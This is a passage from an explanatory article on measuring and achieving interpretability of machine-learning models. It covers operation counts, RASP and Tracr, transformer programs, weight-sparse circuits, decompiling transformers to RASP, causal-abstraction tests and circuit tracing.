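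Three of the researchers read 31 articles with the model's summaries and guessed the program that produced each summary. After studying ten examples of real programs, they guessed again. To score each guess, the team ran the guessed program and measured how many two-word sequences its output shared with the model's summary. The average score rose from 62.8 to 66.8 out of 100, improving on 61 per cent of the articles and declining on 10 per cent. The participants were experts who had designed the system, and without a control group it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from a second attempt at the same articles.

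This test comes closer than most to measuring whether someone can follow the computation. But each of the three operations is a neural network, which the participants treated as a primitive. In a separate check, the operations did what their names describe in 80 to 98 per cent of cases, and merging was the least reliable. A person who predicted the right program could still be wrong about what one of its steps would return.

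### Size, branches and the cost of a cosine

Counting takes much less effort than testing readers, but every count depends on a choice of what to count. Billa and colleagues count the non-zero weights in linear models and measure the size of the tree in decision trees. They do not compare these numbers across types of model, since there is no objective way to say how many weights are as hard to read as one question in a tree.

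Programmers have long used a measure called cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program. For simple code, it equals the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one. The shop's five-line program has one decision, about free postage, and scores 2. The bank's decision tree has 511 questions and scores 512, although each applicant's path includes only nine of them. A linear model with 10,000 inputs, written as one long sum, scores 1.

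The score can therefore be low for a calculation that would take a person days. The score also depends on how the programmer writes the code. For example, if each neuron's weighted sum counts as a single operation, an MLP layer with 2,048 neurons scores 3 when the code loops over the neurons and uses one condition to replace negative results with zero. The same layer scores 2,049 if the programmer writes out a separate condition for each neuron instead of using a loop.

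Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, let people's answers determine how much each feature should count. They put multiple-choice questions about mathematical formulas to 334 people and received 2,672 answers. Some questions asked for the approximate output for given inputs, and others asked about general properties, such as whether the formula could ever be negative. The researchers combined the share of correct answers with people's confidence, and fitted this score:

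score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × non-arithmetic operations − 4.5 × nested non-arithmetic operations

Size is the total number of variables, constants and operations. Non-arithmetic operations include sines, cosines and square roots, and they are nested when one is applied directly to the result of another. Adding a constant to a formula increases its size by two and its operations by one, which lowers the score by 0.9. Applying a cosine to a sine already in the formula adds one to each of the four counts (size, operations, non-arithmetic operations and nested ones) and lowers the score by 8.6, nearly ten times as much. Both changes would add the same amount to a plain count of operations.

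The fit is fairly rough, with an average error of 26 per cent. The weights come from a survey shared mainly among universities and mathematics enthusiasts. People who rarely use cosines would probably find them even harder, and people with calculators might find them no harder than additions.

### Forty thousand policies in plain Python

Kohler and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to measure both of Lipton's subtypes without readers. They work on reinforcement learning, in which a model uses rewards to learn a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The best policies are usually neural networks, so they started with expert networks for control problems, simulated robots and Atari games, and trained smaller models to imitate them.

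In the simplest kind of imitation, the small model learns only from situations the expert encounters, so it tends to fail when its own mistakes lead to situations the expert never reaches. In a better method, DAgger, the small model acts, the expert supplies the right action for each situation it reaches, and training continues with these examples added to the data. The researchers used these and similar methods to produce about 40,000 policies, including linear models, ordinary decision trees, oblique trees (which test weighted sums of inputs) and small neural networks.

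The researchers measured simulatability by inference, as the number of seconds a computer takes to choose one action, and by size, as the length of the policy's code in bytes. At first, policies of the same type got almost the same results whether they had few parameters or many, which made little sense because earlier studies with people had found that larger trees are harder to understand.

The problem was how the code was written. A program normally runs a policy through a single call to a software library, such as "policy.predict". The call takes the same amount of code for a large tree as for a small one, and much of its running time is probably fixed overhead. Comparisons between types of policy are also unfair if a library runs one type with fast array operations and another step by step.

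Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfolded" every policy, which means rewriting it as plain Python that does one operation after another, with nothing hidden in a library. One linear policy drives a car that has to swing back and forth in a valley until it can climb out. With rounded numbers and clearer names, it unfolds to:

```
left  =  0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575
none  = −0.205 × position + 22.592 × velocity − 0.630
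right = −0.763 × position +  8.237 × velocity + 0.054
push in the direction with the highest score
```

At position −0.5 and velocity 0.02, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the car pushes right. A person needs six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and two comparisons to work this out, which takes 140 seconds at ten seconds each.

Once unfolded, larger policies had longer code and took longer to run. Trees ran faster than networks because each decision follows only one path through the tree. But networks could have shorter code than trees with a similar number of parameters, which fits Lipton's point that a compact network can be easier to follow than a large tree.

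No type of policy was best at everything. A network gave the best balance of performance and simplicity in a spacecraft-landing game, and a tree did in Pong. The number of input values best predicted both measurements. Some simple policies could handle Pong, which has 20 inputs, but none of the small models reached the target score in Seaquest, which has 180.

The researchers did not test any of these policies on people. They consider the method validated partly because its results agree with earlier user studies and with Lipton. But the user studies found trees easier than networks, and Lipton said networks can be easier than trees, so the method could agree with one of them whichever type it rated easier. Kohler and colleagues also found that simpler networks take less time to verify, meaning to prove that they never choose certain actions in certain situations, which is useful evidence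 about software but not much evidence about human readers.

### What time and size leave out

Running time and operation counts measure work, which a person can do without gaining any insight. Someone who works through the car's policy at one position and velocity learns only that it pushes right there. To learn what the policy does in general, they have to compare the three lines. At position −0.5, the policy pushes left when the velocity is below about −0.009. Above that, it pushes right, until the car is moving so fast that the policy stops pushing. So the policy mostly pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. Working out this summary takes only a few more lines of algebra, but counting the policy's operations doesn't show whether such a summary exists.

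An average running time can also be far shorter than the time the most difficult inputs take. Kohler and colleagues average over situations that arise when a policy acts, which is sensible for judging everyday use. But a reader investigating a rare accident may need to follow a much longer path than usual, just as some starting numbers give the halving-and-tripling program a much longer run. Code size covers every input at once, so it better measures how hard a model is to search for a fault, but it does not identify which parts the reader will need.

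Size in bytes depends on details that have little to do with how hard the code is to follow. The original code for the car calls its three scores y0, y1 and y2. Names such as "left" and "right" help the reader, but they make the file longer and so give it a worse score on this measure.

Unfolding creates a larger problem for programs with high-level functions. Suppose a program uses the same 20-line function 50 times. A reader has to learn 20 lines and then recognise 50 calls, or 70 lines in total. The function alone takes up 1,000 lines once it is unfolded. Someone who already knows what the function returns need only read the 50 calls. The policies that Kohler and colleagues measured contain no such functions, so unfolding them does little harm, but the method would unfairly penalise a well-organised program. Kohler and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty with loops, whose unfolded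 length can change between situations.

Leaving everything folded is no better, since "policy.predict" would then count as one easy step for any policy. A fairer count would unfold everything except the functions that a particular reader can use as primitives, and would weight each primitive by its difficulty. Researchers could estimate these weights with a survey like the one by Virgolin and colleagues, asking people to predict what "sort" or "find the previous match" returns and recording how often they are right and how long they take.

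## Turning transformers into readable programs

To describe a transformer with high-level functions, researchers need functions that people understand and that transformers can carry out. RASP, a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, provides such functions. Researchers first used it to build transformers from programs. They then trained transformers with special constraints so that they could convert them into programs, and in 2026 they recovered programs from small transformers trained normally.

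### The operations of RASP

A RASP program works on a whole text at once, and each of its variables holds one value for every position. Every program starts with two variables, the tokens and their positions, counted from 0. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) explain which part of a transformer each RASP operation resembles.

An element-wise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there, as an MLP does.

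Select compares every position with every other position, using a condition such as "equal" or "less than", and returns a grid of yes and no answers. Aggregate then averages a variable over the positions marked yes. Together they function as an attention head, with select replacing the queries and keys and aggregate replacing the values. The variables correspond to the contents of the residual stream.

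This program computes what share of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x   = 1 if the token is x, otherwise 0
so_far = select(earlier positions and this one)
share  = aggregate(so_far, is_x)
```

For the text "x a c x", the variables are:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions selected | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
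| share | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Another short program sorts a list of different numbers. Given 30, 10 and 20, it counts how many numbers in the list are no larger than each one, which gives 3, 1 and 2. It then moves 30 to third place, 10 to first and 20 to second.

RASP simplifies what a transformer does. Its select operation answers only yes or no, whereas a real attention head gives every position some weight.

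### From programs to transformers

Tracr is a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. It builds the program's dependency graph and lists the values each variable can take. It turns each element-wise operation into an MLP and each pair of select and aggregate into an attention head, and arranges them in layers so that each value is computed before the steps that use it. Each variable has its own part of the residual stream.

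The program that counts x's becomes a transformer with a stream of 14 numbers, of which 12 describe the input, one holds is_x and one holds the share. An MLP computes is_x, and then an attention head computes the share. Because attention layers and MLPs have to alternate, the transformer also has an attention layer at the start and an MLP at the end, both of which do nothing.

Researchers can test interpretability tools on compiled transformers because they already know which program each one runs. But *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that, unlike trained transformers, compiled ones have all-or-nothing attention and often have more layers than they need.

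Lindner and colleagues made some compiled transformers more realistic by training them to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed transformers dropped unnecessary information and stored less important variables in superposition. A transformer that runs a readable program may therefore still have a residual stream that a person can't read. We can't learn from Tracr whether ordinary training ever produces such programs, because a person wrote every program it compiles.

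### Transformers that convert exactly to Python

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) learns programs by training a transformer, restricted so that software can always convert the result to Python. The residual stream holds a list of named variables, and every head or MLP reads a few of them and adds a new one. A typical head pairs each possible query value with one key value, then copies a value from the nearest position with that key. Each MLP reads only two variables, so the software can replace it with a lookup table covering every pair of input values.

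Training needs quantities it can adjust gradually, so at first the model has probabilities for which variables to read and which values to match. At the end of training, the software picks the most likely option for each choice and writes the model as code. The program gives exactly the same outputs as the finished model.

The researchers tried seven small tasks, with at most 16 tokens for the two bracket tasks and eight for the others. For each task, the table gives the best model's accuracy and the length of its program before and after software removed redundant code.

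| Task | Accuracy | Lines before | Lines after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 99.8% | 1,893 | 713 |
| Count how often each token occurs | 100% | 324 | 160 |
| Count how many different tokens occur equally often | 98.4% | 1,309 | 423 |
| Sort | 99.8% | 1,503 | 635 |
| List tokens by frequency | 75.7% | 1,880 | 666 |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.3% | 9,975 | 892 |
| Check brackets of two types | 99.1% | 5,406 | 733 |

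These programs are much longer than they need to be. A person can write a three-step program that reverses a string of any length: find the position of the end marker, subtract the current position from it, and copy the token at the resulting position. For "a b b c", with a start marker at position 0 and the end marker at 5, position 1 gets the token at position 4, which is c. The trained model's program takes 713 lines to reverse strings of at most eight tokens.

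Some of the extra length comes from rules of thumb. In one sorting program of about 300 lines, a head at early positions checks whether the list contains a 1, and at most of the later positions it checks for a 4. Finding a 1 makes the model more likely to put a 1 near the start. Each rule is easy to follow, but a reader has to combine many of them to work out the sorted list.

The constraints also make training harder. When the researchers raised the maximum length and the number of different tokens to 16, the constrained models fell behind standard transformers on most tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest case. For reversing strings, training from random starting values reached only about 24 per cent accuracy. The researchers then set the attention heads and the MLP's choice of inputs by hand to match the three-step program, and trained the rest. Two of three runs reached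 99.9 per cent and the third reached 81, so the constrained transformer could express the short program, but training usually failed to find it without this help.

The method also worked on some ordinary text. When labelling people, places and organisations in news sentences, the constrained model scored 76.1 out of 100 on a standard measure, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer. Its program sorts 10,000 common words into 32 groups, in four different ways. One group includes "at", "In" and "Saturday", and a word that follows any member of the group is more likely to be labelled a place. A reader can understand this rule, but needs the tables of words to apply it.

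Friedman and colleagues themselves ask whether such programs are easier to understand, especially for harder tasks. They argue that a person can trace the information flow and use ordinary debugging software, but concede that the programs "can still be complicated and non-intuitive".

### Numbers in place of categories

*Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) extended this approach to narrow the performance gap. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Discrete Transformer, in which each variable is instead a single number. This lets the model handle quantities such as the height of a falling object. Its attention heads only copy numbers from one position to another, and small MLPs with two inputs each do the arithmetic.

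After training, software works out what each part does. It tests whether an attention head always copies from a fixed distance back, or always picks the largest or smallest recent value. For each MLP, it finds a formula by symbolic regression. It then combines the results into a Python program.

One task is to return 1 if exactly one of the last two binary digits is 1, and 0 otherwise. The extracted code, with clearer names and rounded numbers, is:

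```
product = 3.57 × (previous − 0.41) × (current − 0.41) − 0.61
output  = −0.56 × product + 0.17 × current + 0.17 × previous
```

Algebra software simplifies this, apart from rounding, to:

```
output = current + previous − 2 × current × previous
```

If both digits are 1, this gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If only one is 1, the last term is zero and the output is 1. A person could run either version, but could easily guess the rule only from the simplified one.

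The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. They scored 98 per cent on checking brackets and 99 per cent on adding binary numbers. They scored 67 per cent on a task about dividing by 3 and only 2 per cent on one about motion in a magnetic field. They also closely matched the correct values on five tasks with continuous quantities.

These are all small tasks with known rules. Zhang and colleagues say the design deliberately gives up some expressive power, and that a task that combines information from many positions may need more layers as the text gets longer.

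### Transformers with very few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI took a less restrictive approach that prescribed no operations. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

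The researchers tested these models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a quotation with a single or double quote mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

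The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. A node here is a single neuron or a single number that a layer reads or writes, and an edge is one non-zero weight. In RASP-like notation, the circuit amounts to this:

```
is_quote = positive at an opening quotation mark
type     = positive for a double mark, negative for a single one
answer   = aggregate(select(is_quote), type)
```

Two neurons in the first MLP compute is_quote and type. An attention head in a later layer uses is_quote as its key, so the last token attends to the opening quotation mark. The head uses type as its value, so it copies the kind of mark.

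A second circuit, with seven nodes and four edges, determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Suppose the cut-off is 0.1. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. Among 100 tokens, the same two brackets give an average of 0.02, so the model would wrongly close only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and found it in the complete model, as well as in dense models of similar ability.

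The researchers correctly predicted a failure they had not yet seen, which is good evidence that they understood the circuit. But each of the three circuits they studied closely took a researcher about a day, and they chose those circuits because they looked simple. The parts of the bracket circuit also have 283 connections to the rest of the model, so the circuit would be hard to find without already knowing the task.

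Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models, and have not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person could take about 14 working years to work through one token in a model with ten million non-zero weights. Only the circuits for particular tasks are small enough to work through by hand.

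Later, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This makes sparse models more decomposable, but it doesn't reduce their size.

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two together, with "bridges" that translate between their internal values. When they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated that change into the dense model's internal values, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark. They describe this result as preliminary.

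### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

None of these methods produces a program from a transformer already trained in the standard way. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) developed a method that does. They tested it on small transformers with GPT-2's design. Each had one to four layers and learned a single task.

The paper's language, D-RASP, is closer to a real transformer than the original RASP is. Its aggregate operation uses softmax weights instead of yes-or-no answers, and its select operation can use any table of numbers to score pairs of positions. Another operation, project, turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens. The method has four main steps.

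**Fixing the scale.** Layer normalisation rescales each vector by a factor that varies with the input. The researchers replace this factor with constants, which they train to change the model's outputs as little as possible. Every later step depends on this replacement, but for some models it changes the outputs too much.

Once the scale is fixed, software can rewrite the whole transformer as a D-RASP program that gives the same outputs. The program starts with two variables, the token and its position, and adds a new variable for each path that information can take through the model.

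In a model with four heads per layer, each head makes a new version of every existing variable, which turns two variables into ten. The researchers also split each MLP into parts that read one variable each, which doubles the number to 20. Each further layer multiplies the number by ten, so a model with four layers ends with 20,000 variables.

The number of lines grows even faster, because a head needs one select line for every pair of variables that could provide its query and key. A head in the fourth layer can read 2,000 variables, which make four million pairs, so the four heads in that layer need 16 million select lines. These are almost all of the program's 16,201,616 lines. The program for a model with one layer and four heads has only 56 lines.

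**Pruning.** The researchers then train a switch for each part of the program. Switching a part off replaces its output with a constant or removes it from an attention score. Training balances the number of parts left on against how much the outputs change. Pruning starts with whole heads and MLPs, then moves to individual paths and pairs, so the software never has to write out all 16 million lines.

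**Naming the operations.** Finally, software tries to replace each remaining table of numbers or MLP with a primitive from a library. One primitive selects positions with the same value as the current position, and another selects the previous position. If no primitive fits, the software simplifies the table where it can, and a person has to work out what the operation does. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34 per cent of select operations, 30 per cent of project operations and 19 per cent of MLP operations.

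The researchers check the program by measuring its match accuracy, the share of inputs on which it makes the same predictions as the original model at every position that counts. They call decompilation successful if match accuracy is at least 90 per cent, and choose the shortest program that reaches that threshold. Because the program is compared with the model, a good one also has to reproduce the model's mistakes.

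On the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the models with one and four layers both shrank to equivalent programs of three lines:

```
shares     = aggregate(all positions, token)
scores     = project(shares)
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

For "a b b c b", the shares of a, b and c are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so b gets the highest score. The 16 million lines reflect the number of routes available in the larger model, almost none of which matter for this task.

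### A four-line program for brackets

One of the models learned to continue a string of brackets that may be nested up to four deep. At each position, it has to say which symbols may come next: an opening bracket, a closing bracket or the end of the string. Its single layer has two heads and a residual stream of 256 numbers, which in the standard design means about 786,000 parameters. With clearer names, the program that Huang and colleagues extracted from it is:

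```
1. shares  = aggregate(all positions, token)
2. scores  = element_wise(shares)
3. logits  = project(scores, unchanged)
4. allowed = sigmoid(logits)
```

Line 1 weights every position so far equally, so it computes what share of the tokens are opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker, regardless of the order of the brackets.

Line 2 turns the three shares into three scores. An opening bracket gets a positive score only if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the share of the start marker. A closing bracket gets a positive score if there are more opening than closing brackets, and the end of the string gets a positive score if there are equal numbers of each.

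The start marker is there because averaging produces shares, while the depth of nesting is a count. The marker appears exactly once, so dividing by its share turns the other shares back into counts:

| Text so far | Share of "(" | Share of ")" | Share of start marker | Depth | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | "(" or end |
| start ( | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | "(" or ")" |
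| start ( ( ( ( | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | 4 | ")" |

Line 3 passes the scores on unchanged. Line 4 applies a sigmoid, which converts each score separately into a number between 0 and 1, because more than one symbol may be allowed.

A person can run this program by counting brackets, but line 2 has no named primitive and relies on a human description of what it does. The researchers illustrate that description with the operation's outputs for 11 sample inputs, and anyone who uses it assumes that it also holds for other inputs.

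For similar tasks, the researchers decompiled models for depths of two, four and 12, though the programs for two and 12 are more complicated and give opening and closing brackets different weights. They could not decompile the model for depth three because fixing its scale changed its behaviour too much.

Other programs are just as direct. The sorting program finds the smallest number larger than the current one and writes it next. The program for copying a string without repeated tokens is the two-function program described earlier, and the software expressed all of that program's operations as primitives.

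### Which models have short programs

The researchers trained the models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Earlier work had conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program exists for the task, which gave the researchers reason to expect a link between performance on longer inputs and readable programs. A model that has learned a short program should keep working as inputs get longer, while one that relies on many special cases may not.

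The main results largely fit this idea. "Generalised" here means at least 90 per cent accuracy on inputs of 101 to 150 tokens.

| Kind of task | Best model generalised | Of these, decompiled | Best model did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting and copying | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Decompilation found no program for five of the formal languages, although the models generalised on them. In all five, layer normalisation did something that fixed constants could not replace. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these models might still follow short programs that the method misses.

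Decompiled models also generalise less reliably than the table suggests. The researchers trained ten more models for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random starting values. For a task that interleaves three strings and asks for the more common digit in each, they decompiled two models although none of the ten generalised. For reversing a string, they decompiled nine although only eight generalised.

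Part of the connection might come from how the researchers tested the programs. A program had to match the model on inputs of up to 150 tokens, and a model that fails on long inputs may behave too erratically there for any short program to match. To check this, the researchers took six models that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but failed on much longer inputs, and required a match only up to 50 tokens. Three of the six could then be decompiled. The other three still could not, so this method can fail to recover a short program even from a model that does its task almost perfectly.

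When decompilation works, it can remove differences between models that do not matter to a reader. All ten models trained to find the most frequent character decompiled to the same program, although pruning had left seven different sets of connections. A program describes what a head does but does not identify the head.

These results cover whole models, but only small ones that each learned one artificial task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be a simple RASP program, because its training data is so varied. They suggest that language models may contain short programs for particular jobs, such as copying, but have not tested this.

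### Python programs for attention in language models

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, work with real language models but describe only their attention heads. They record how much weight each head gives to each earlier token in a set of simple children's stories. They give a summary of these patterns to another language model, which writes Python programs meant to predict them from the text alone. After one round of feedback and revision, they test every program on every head and keep the best match for each. Writing all the programs cost about $150.

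The similarity score is the sum of the smaller of the real and predicted weights for each pair of tokens, divided by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the program puts all its weight on the first. The smaller weights add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1.3, so the similarity is 54 per cent, even though the program picked the token to which the head gives the most weight.

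The researchers say that fewer than 1,000 programs can approximate the 1,520 heads of GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B. The paper's main text gives average similarities between programs and heads of 69, 74 and 79 per cent for the three models, but an appendix gives conflicting figures of 61 per cent for GPT-2 and 67 per cent for TinyLlama. The programs did worse on BERT, a fourth model, whose heads can also attend to later tokens.

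Many of the best programs are very simple. A large share of GPT-2's heads mostly attend to the first token, regardless of the text. For about 96 per cent of GPT-2's heads, the best-matching program was written for a different head, which suggests that a few general patterns describe many heads fairly well.

To test whether the programs capture what the heads contribute, the researchers used them to set the attention weights and ran the rest of each model as usual. The researchers replaced the best-matched heads first. Replacing a quarter of the heads increased perplexity by as little as 16 per cent on average. Programs from the wrong category increased it by more than 1,000 per cent after the first 5 to 10 per cent of heads had been replaced, so the attention pattern clearly matters.

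Removing a head is a harder baseline to beat, because some heads may contribute very little. In GPT-2 and Llama, replacing heads with programs always increased perplexity less than removing them did. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or removed.

On six question-answering tests, the models did about as well as before with up to 30 to 40 per cent of their heads replaced. But GPT-2 and TinyLlama did almost as well with heads removed as with heads replaced, until about half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama were gone. For those two models, the result mostly shows that the tests do not depend much on the heads that are easiest to describe.

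The programs also leave most of the computation unchanged. They replace only the queries and keys, which make up about a sixth of the parameters in a GPT-2 block, so replacing a quarter of the heads replaces about 4 per cent of the parameters in the blocks. A person working out the next word by hand could use the programs to find where these heads attend, but would still have to compute the values, the other heads and all the MLPs number by number.

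## When a readable description counts as the model

A person can run the four-line bracket program without a mistake and still be wrong about the transformer it came from. Running the program simulates the program. It also simulates the model only if the two match closely enough, and people who call a description faithful can mean any of three things:

- It gives the same outputs as the model on the inputs somebody has tested.
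- It gives the same outputs on every input the model could receive.
- It reaches those outputs through the same intermediate steps.

### Three ways to check a list

A small task shows how far apart these standards are. A model receives a list of three numbers, each of them 1, 2 or 3, and has to decide whether all three numbers appear. The answer is yes for [3, 1, 2] and no for [1, 2, 2]. Here are three programs for the job:

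```
sort:   put the numbers in ascending order; yes if the result is 1, 2, 3
count:  count the different numbers; yes if there are 3
sum:    add the numbers; yes if the total is 6
```

The programs agree on 26 of the 27 possible lists and differ only on [2, 2, 2], which adds up to 6. Suppose the model sorts, but someone thinks it adds, and tests this on ten of the 27 lists chosen at random. There is a 17 in 27 chance, or 63 per cent, that the ten lists don't include [2, 2, 2], in which case all ten predictions would be correct even though the person has the wrong program.

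The sorting and counting programs agree on all 27 lists, so comparing their outputs on those lists can't distinguish them. If someone also allows the number 4, the counting program accepts [1, 2, 4] and the sorting program rejects it. A claim about "every input" therefore covers only the inputs allowed at the time, and may fail when others are added.

Nobody can check a language model on every input in this way, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 texts of 20 tokens. Testing a random sample supports a weaker claim. If a description matches the model on all of 3,000 random inputs, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that the description fails on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs of the same kind. The test gives little evidence about inputs of another kind, such as texts written to trick the model.

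Friedman and colleagues' programs match their constrained transformers on every input, while Huang and colleagues' pruned programs only have to match on most test inputs.

Agreement on tested inputs may be enough for predicting everyday behaviour. It is not enough for simulatability in Lipton's sense, because a reader who runs the counting program has not simulated a model that sorts, even though the two always give the same answers. But the steps need to match only down to the reader's primitives, so a reader who treats sorting as one step can sort the numbers by any method.

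### Swapping a value between two runs

Researchers test whether a description's steps match the model's by changing steps in both and comparing the effects. A description is a causal abstraction of a model if each of its variables corresponds to a part of the model, and changing the variable affects the description's output in the same way that changing the part affects the model's. In an interchange test, a researcher runs the description and the model on the same two inputs. In each, the researcher replaces an intermediate value from one run with the corresponding value from the other, then checks whether the description's output and the model's output change in the same way.

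Suppose a tiny network does the list task by adding. Neuron A holds the sum of the first two numbers and neuron B holds the third. The last step adds A and B and returns yes if the total is 6. Two descriptions of this network are:

```
front:  s = first + second    total = s + third
back:   t = second + third    total = first + t
```

Both always give the right total. To find out which one has the right steps, take the lists [1, 3, 1] and [3, 2, 2]:

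| | [1, 3, 1] | [3, 2, 2] |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 4 | 5 |
| Neuron B | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 5 (no) | 7 (no) |

According to "front", s is 5 for the list [3, 2, 2]. Moving this value into the run on [1, 3, 1] gives a total of 5 + 1 = 6, so the description predicts yes. The corresponding change in the network replaces the 4 in neuron A with 5, which makes the network's total 6 and its answer yes. Both original runs ended in no, so the network can't have got this answer by repeating one of them.

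According to "back", t is 4 for [3, 2, 2], and moving it gives a total of 1 + 4 = 5. Nothing in the network behaves like t, because replacing neuron A gives 6, replacing neuron B gives 4 + 2 = 6, and replacing both gives 7. No combination of the two neurons could hold t, because neuron A has mixed the second number with the first.

A tester who looked only at the final answers might have missed this. Replacing both neurons gives a total of 7 and the answer "no", which is also the answer "back" predicts. Such tests need many pairs of inputs, and preferably an output more detailed than yes or no.

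Even many successful swaps do not prove that a model uses a proposed algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats alignment with the algorithm as necessary but not sufficient to show this. A large model has vastly more places to look for t than the three in the tiny network, so a researcher who searches long enough may find a part that passes by accident.

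### More than one description can fit

The same paper cites a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that makes the difficulty worse. They showed that one algorithm can fit several circuits in a network, and one circuit can fit several algorithms. This affects both researchers who start with an algorithm and look for it in the network and those who start with a circuit and try to say what it does.

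*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations* therefore addresses the easier problem of determining whether two models share an algorithm, whatever that algorithm is. The method makes variants of each model by altering components that do not affect its behaviour on the task. It then measures how closely a linear transformation can turn one model's internal vectors into another's. The score is near 1 if a model is no closer to its own variants than to the other model, and 0 if it is always closer to its own variants.

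To test the method, the researchers wrote six programs for a ten-number version of the list task, four that sort and two that count. They turned each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of it. All 600 models were at least 96 per cent accurate, so it was hard to tell them apart by their outputs. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

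They also tested language models on sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a bottle. The average score was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. If a small Pythia model and a large one do this task the same way, a reader could study the small one and learn about both. But the method doesn't produce the description, and it depends on earlier research to identify the components the task needs.

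### A readable stand-in for a language model

Small transformers trained on a single task are very different from commercial language models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tried to follow how information flows through Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, and through a smaller 18-layer model. Individual neurons were too hard to interpret, so they instead studied a "replacement model", in which a second network replaces the MLPs.

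The units of this second network are called features. Each one reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The network is trained to reproduce the original MLP outputs with few features active at once. The largest version for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which about 88 are active on an average token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the tokens it makes more likely. One feature might respond to the word "digital", and another might make words that begin with D more likely.

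This replacement does poorly at matching the original model's outputs. It picked the same next token as the original 18-layer model about half the time on prompts where that model was right but less than 80 per cent confident.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust the replacement for each prompt. They hold the attention weights and layer normalisation factors fixed at the values recorded from the original model's run. They also add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output. In the toy transformer that continued "Thanks for all", the MLP added 0.78 to the stream. If the features supplied 0.70, the error term would be the missing 0.08. With these corrections the replacement's outputs match the original model's exactly, but only because the error terms supply whatever the features miss.

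The result is an attribution graph for one prompt. Its nodes are the tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of an edge is the activity of its source feature times a weight, so an activity of 2 and a weight of 0.3 contribute 0.6 to the next feature. The strengths of the edges into a feature add up to its total input, just as contributions to the residual stream add up.

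Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so software prunes the graph to the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. The pruned graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains about four-fifths of the behaviour that the full graph explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. The researchers then group similar features by hand and draw a much simpler diagram.

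For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model writes "DAG". In the simplified graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that favour each word's first letter in the right position, which activate features for saying "DAG". A person can follow this in a minute. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

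### Do the steps match?

Because the error terms guarantee the right output, only intervening on the model can show whether it takes the steps in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues changed groups of features in the original model, usually by reversing the sign of their activity, and checked whether later features and the output changed as the graph predicted.

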